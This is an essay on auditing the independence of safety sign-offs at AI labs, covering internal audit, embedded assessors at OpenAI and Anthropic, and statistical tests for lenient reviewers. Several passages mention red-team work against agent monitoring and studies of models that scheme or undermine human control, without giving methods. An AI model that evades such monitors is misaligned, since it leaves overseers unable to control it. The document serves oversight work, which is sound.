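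Schuett thinks auditors at an AI developer could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to. A reviewer whose objection was missing from the final report could then tell an auditor, rather than having to go to the project lead or the press. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in ordinary companies, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

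Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow the work down and that their value depends on whether they can recognise bad practices. An auditor who has spent ten years on payment controls may not recognise a weak test of a model.

In their December 2025 design, Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels. The examples in the third column are illustrations.

| Level | What auditors examine | Example from a release sign-off | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
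|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's behaviour and dangerous abilities | Does the filter block as much as the safety report claims? | Fast | High |
| System | Monitoring, access controls and incident response | Does an alert reach someone who can act on it? | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, release gates and overrides | Did the person named in the rules make the decision? | Slowly | Low |

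Whether an approval is independent is mostly a governance question, so a lab can test much of it with little effort and without examining the model. But an auditor cannot determine from records alone whether a reviewer was too lenient about a flaw, and needs help from someone who understands the flaw.

Gomez and colleagues describe one staffing option in which a permanent head of audit inside the company hires outside specialists for particular jobs. The head of audit can read internal messages that the company would hesitate to show an outsider, and the specialists supply the technical judgment. A fully internal team would protect secrets better but raise more doubts about its independence, and a fully external one would do the opposite. The mixed team looks like the best choice for testing a sign-off.

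Gomez and colleagues consider audit schedules ranging from yearly to continuous. At a lab that releases a model every two months, a yearly audit could find a problem that had already affected six releases. Quarterly checks of the records, with a quick extra review after any override, would suit such a lab better.

The auditors' access matters as much as their schedule. They can learn how the company designed its sign-off from policies, organisation charts and formal reports, but they also need interviews, incident records, test results and logs to learn how it works in practice. A lab can limit the security risk by giving them access for a fixed period or letting them read the most sensitive files in a closed environment.

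The auditors need to be independent too. Under IIA rules, an auditor who ran the release process in the past twelve months should not test it. An auditor who helped design the process has an interest in defending their own advice.

### Outside assessors inside labs

Labs have recently made more visible efforts to work with outside assessors. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these testers usually access a model through an external interface. They can see how the model responds, but not how the company monitors it or who had concerns about it.

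*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for going further. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

The first two assessments of this kind were small. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often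 unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously. Assessors would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the assessors would tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board.

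These terms are good for testing a sign-off, but Charnock and colleagues designed them mainly for other subjects. Their minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), though they hope assessors will later cover more. An assessor who studied only those three subjects could describe a model's faults accurately without learning that an executive had persuaded a reviewer not to mention them.

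### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes from all four.

| Assessor | Subject | Facts that bear on its independence |
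|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Sends six people for four months, and has worked with OpenAI on this subject before |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the run and access that OpenAI has agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access |
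| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety |

Goodfire's role is largely advisory. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it resembles contract work. That may be a good use of Goodfire's skills, but OpenAI's board should not treat Goodfire as an independent judge of safeguards it helps to improve. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor will still find it awkward to judge a company that may make another offer.

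Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI included stress-testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. If OpenAI changed those methods on Apollo's advice, Apollo may be judging its own suggestions. Someone should trace who recommended each change, as with an internal reviewer.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In Transluce's case, OpenAI reviews each person beforehand and can screen for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to reject a tester who owns shares in a rival, but much less reason to reject one who is too friendly with its own staff. The assessor's organisation or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should therefore check whether testers are too close to OpenAI staff.

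A cooling-off period can also protect both trade secrets and the assessor's judgment. Charnock and colleagues mention it as a way to protect trade secrets, since an assessor might otherwise go straight to a competitor. To protect the assessor's judgment, it has to cover work for the lab as well. Assessors should not judge work they recently did for the lab or take a job there soon after reporting on it. An assessor who hopes for an offer from the lab might go easy on it, like the auditors who expected to become managers.

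OpenAI's terms also restrict what assessors can publish. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full version of the report. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

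Apollo's restriction would make it much harder to test independence. A reviewer is more likely to mention pressure in conversation than to write it down, so an assessor might hear about it from three people and have no document to cite. OpenAI would then have to confirm that its own managers had pressured a reviewer.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit the day they read about it, but less sense for a finding that managers pressured a reviewer, which gives attackers nothing to exploit.

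Critics object mostly to the limits on assessors' access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A reviewer who wanted to report pressure from a manager would probably not contact Apollo under that rule.

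OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak is in dispute with the company, but Transluce agrees with him on this point. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's and describes the pilot as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027.

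### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

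METR's assessment of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates the effect of such redactions. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A board that receives the full version can assess it better than the public can.

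Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that assessors should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Non-financial ties can also threaten objectivity. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

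Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms do not remove the friendships. In a field this small, a rule against all social ties might leave nobody qualified to do the work. It would be practical to bar assessors from examining decisions made by a close friend, a partner or a housemate. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an assessor the lab can send home is in much the same position as an auditor the chief executive can dismiss. Anthropic could reduce that threat by letting only its board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, end an assessment early.

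### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors will soon be more common. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

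The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Auditors need criteria to judge against, so those who start in December will probably have to use each company's own release rules. They could spend that month recording who makes which decisions and collecting dated copies of past decisions, which they will need under any standard.

A company can form a safety team by a deadline without deciding whether the team will advise, approve or do both. A company that is still creating its team can state the team's role in the team's founding document.

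Charnock and colleagues also point to an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. Such an audit can establish that the right person signed the required form, but it may not reveal whether that person felt able to refuse.

### Why a count of refusals misleads

If a safety team has never refused a model, a director can learn very little from that about whether the team is independent. The team's advice may have been so good that the builders fixed every serious problem before they submitted their models, or the reviewers may have stopped objecting because nobody listened.

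A high number of refusals can also mislead. A reviewer may refuse models over trivial faults to look strict, and builders may submit unfinished work because a refusal comes with free testing.

Chance makes the count even less useful. Suppose a sound reviewer would object to 10% of submissions, and the submissions are unrelated to each other. The reviewer would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of approving 20 in a row, so a record of 20 approvals and no refusals could still come from a sound reviewer. The chance falls below 5% only at 29 approvals in a row, which would take nearly five years at one release every two months.

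The result depends heavily on how many submissions deserve an objection:

| Submissions a sound reviewer would object to | Chance of 20 approvals in a row | Approvals in a row needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |

Nobody knows what share of submissions at a real lab deserve an objection. Good advice lowers that share, which makes the team's record of refusals a weaker test of its approvals. If advisers fix so many problems that only 2% of submissions still deserve an objection, the director would have to wait about 25 years for an unbroken run of approvals to look suspicious.

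### Records that are harder to fake

A better test looks for marks that an independent reviewer would leave even on a model that the lab eventually released.

**Written dissent** is the first thing to collect. Reviewers should record their own conclusions before they meet, and the lab should keep those notes with the final report so that an auditor can find out what happened to each objection. If seven reviewers have worked on six borderline models and never disagreed in writing, the auditor should interview them separately.

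Reviewers also attach conditions, such as releasing a model only to 50 testers until its monitoring covers a second language. These deserve more attention than refusals because there are more of them. Suppose a lab's reviewers imposed 12 conditions last year, and the builders met nine before launch, met two a month after launch, and forgot the last one. The auditor should ask who allowed the three launches with unmet conditions. It also helps to note how much extra work or delay each condition caused, because a reviewer who has given in to the builders may still ask for "continued monitoring" that they were going to do anyway.

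**Delayed launches** are good evidence of independence if the lab can explain the delays. Zico Kolter also testified that questions from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had often held up models without a formal request for delay, and that the committee had met no pushback. A count of refusals would not include those delays. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. A lab should record the planned date, the new date, who asked for the change and what the extra time uncovered. Launches slip for many reasons, and without a record made at the time, a company could later credit its safety team with a delay caused by a chip shortage.

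Finally, an auditor should list every change to a test, threshold or pass mark that someone made after seeing the results. Some changes are legitimate, since a test can be broken. But if the limit on missed questions rose from 2% to 4% the day after the filter missed 4%, the auditor should ask a specialist who has not seen that result whether the new limit makes sense.

The direction of these changes also matters. If late changes were equally likely to make approval easier or harder, six in a row would all make it easier less than 2% of the time. The pattern may be innocent, because people naturally recheck a test that a good model fails and seldom recheck one that a bad model passes. That habit still favours release, and the lab should correct it by rechecking some of the passes.

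### Reviewing past decisions a second time

All of these records depend on what people chose to write down. A repeat review tests the judgment itself by having someone who gave no advice on the model, and does not know the first verdict, decide again from the same evidence. On the related question of outside assessors, EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks their expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

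An auditor could run the review like this:

1. Choose the decisions by a fixed rule, such as the ten most recent on which the first reviewer had advised the builders and the ten most recent on which they had not. Otherwise someone may pick the flattering ones.
2. Rebuild the evidence as it stood on the day. Remove the verdict, the names and anything that people learned after the release.
3. Ask the second reviewer for a written verdict with reasons, and for a rating of how difficult the decision was.
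4. Compare the verdicts. Record whether the second reviewer was stricter or more lenient, because only stricter verdicts suggest that the first reviewer went easy on the builders.

Imagine that a lab does this for 20 past decisions. In every disagreement, the second reviewer was stricter.

| | Second reviewer disagreed | Second reviewer agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer had advised | 5 | 5 | 10 |
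| First reviewer had not advised | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The second row roughly shows how often experts at this lab disagree when nobody has advice to defend. The rate in the first row is five times as high. This may mean the advisers' approvals are not independent, but with only six disagreements, the difference could also be chance.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables like this one, measures how easily luck could produce it. Suppose advice makes no difference, so that the six disagreements fall at random among the 20 decisions. There are 38,760 ways to choose six decisions from 20. In 2,520 of them, exactly five of the six fall in the group where the reviewer had advised, and in another 210, all six do. The chance of a result at least this lopsided is therefore:

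(2,520 + 210) ÷ 38,760 ≈ 0.07

This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only results that point towards lenient advisers. The lab may use it if it decided beforehand to look for leniency, and the experiments on auditors are a good reason to look for it. Otherwise, the lab should also count equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.14. Both values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

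The lab should not conclude that its advisers are unbiased. Even if second reviewers' true disagreement rates were 50% for advised decisions and 10% for the others, a review of 20 decisions would reach the threshold only about 47% of the time. A review of 40 decisions, 20 in each group, would reach it about 84% of the time. If the lab then found the same proportions, with disagreement on 10 of the 20 advised decisions and 2 of the 20 others, the p-value would be about 0.007.

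A lab that releases a model every two months would need almost seven years to make 40 release decisions, so it also has to test smaller decisions, such as how serious a flaw was, whether a safeguard met its threshold or whether to grant an exception. Five of these per release would give it 40 in 16 months.

Smaller decisions also make it easier to hide the first verdict from a second reviewer. A reviewer who recognises last spring's model will know that it was released and therefore approved, but few people will remember how a colleague rated one flaw in its filter.

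Five decisions about one model are less informative than five about different models, because the same people made them under the same deadline. If a lab compares whole releases, with five decisions in each and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 40 decisions provide only about as much information as 22 unrelated ones. The lab would do better to compare, within each release, the safeguards a reviewer advised on with those they did not, because the launch pressure is the same for both. The simple version of Fisher's test does not account for this grouping, so the lab would need a statistician to choose a method that does.

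Even a clear difference could have other explanations. Builders may ask for advice mainly on their hardest problems, where experts disagree more anyway. The auditor can use the difficulty ratings to compare decisions that were about equally hard. The second reviewer may also be wrong, having missed something the first reviewer learned from months of advising the builders. The auditor should therefore show each disagreement to the first reviewer and ask for the evidence behind the original verdict. If the first reviewer can point to a test result in the file that the second overlooked, the disagreement is not a sign of bias.

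The auditor can also test the second reviewers by slipping in a few files with a serious flaw that everyone agrees should have stopped the release. A second reviewer who approves those too is probably skimming, so their agreement with the first reviewer means little.

A lab can act before it has a significant result. If second reviewers keep rating flaws as more serious than the advisers did, the lab can have someone else judge how serious the flaws are in safeguards the advisers recommended, which would take a few days per release. It should also run some repeat reviews before a launch, while a disagreement can still change the decision, instead of years later.
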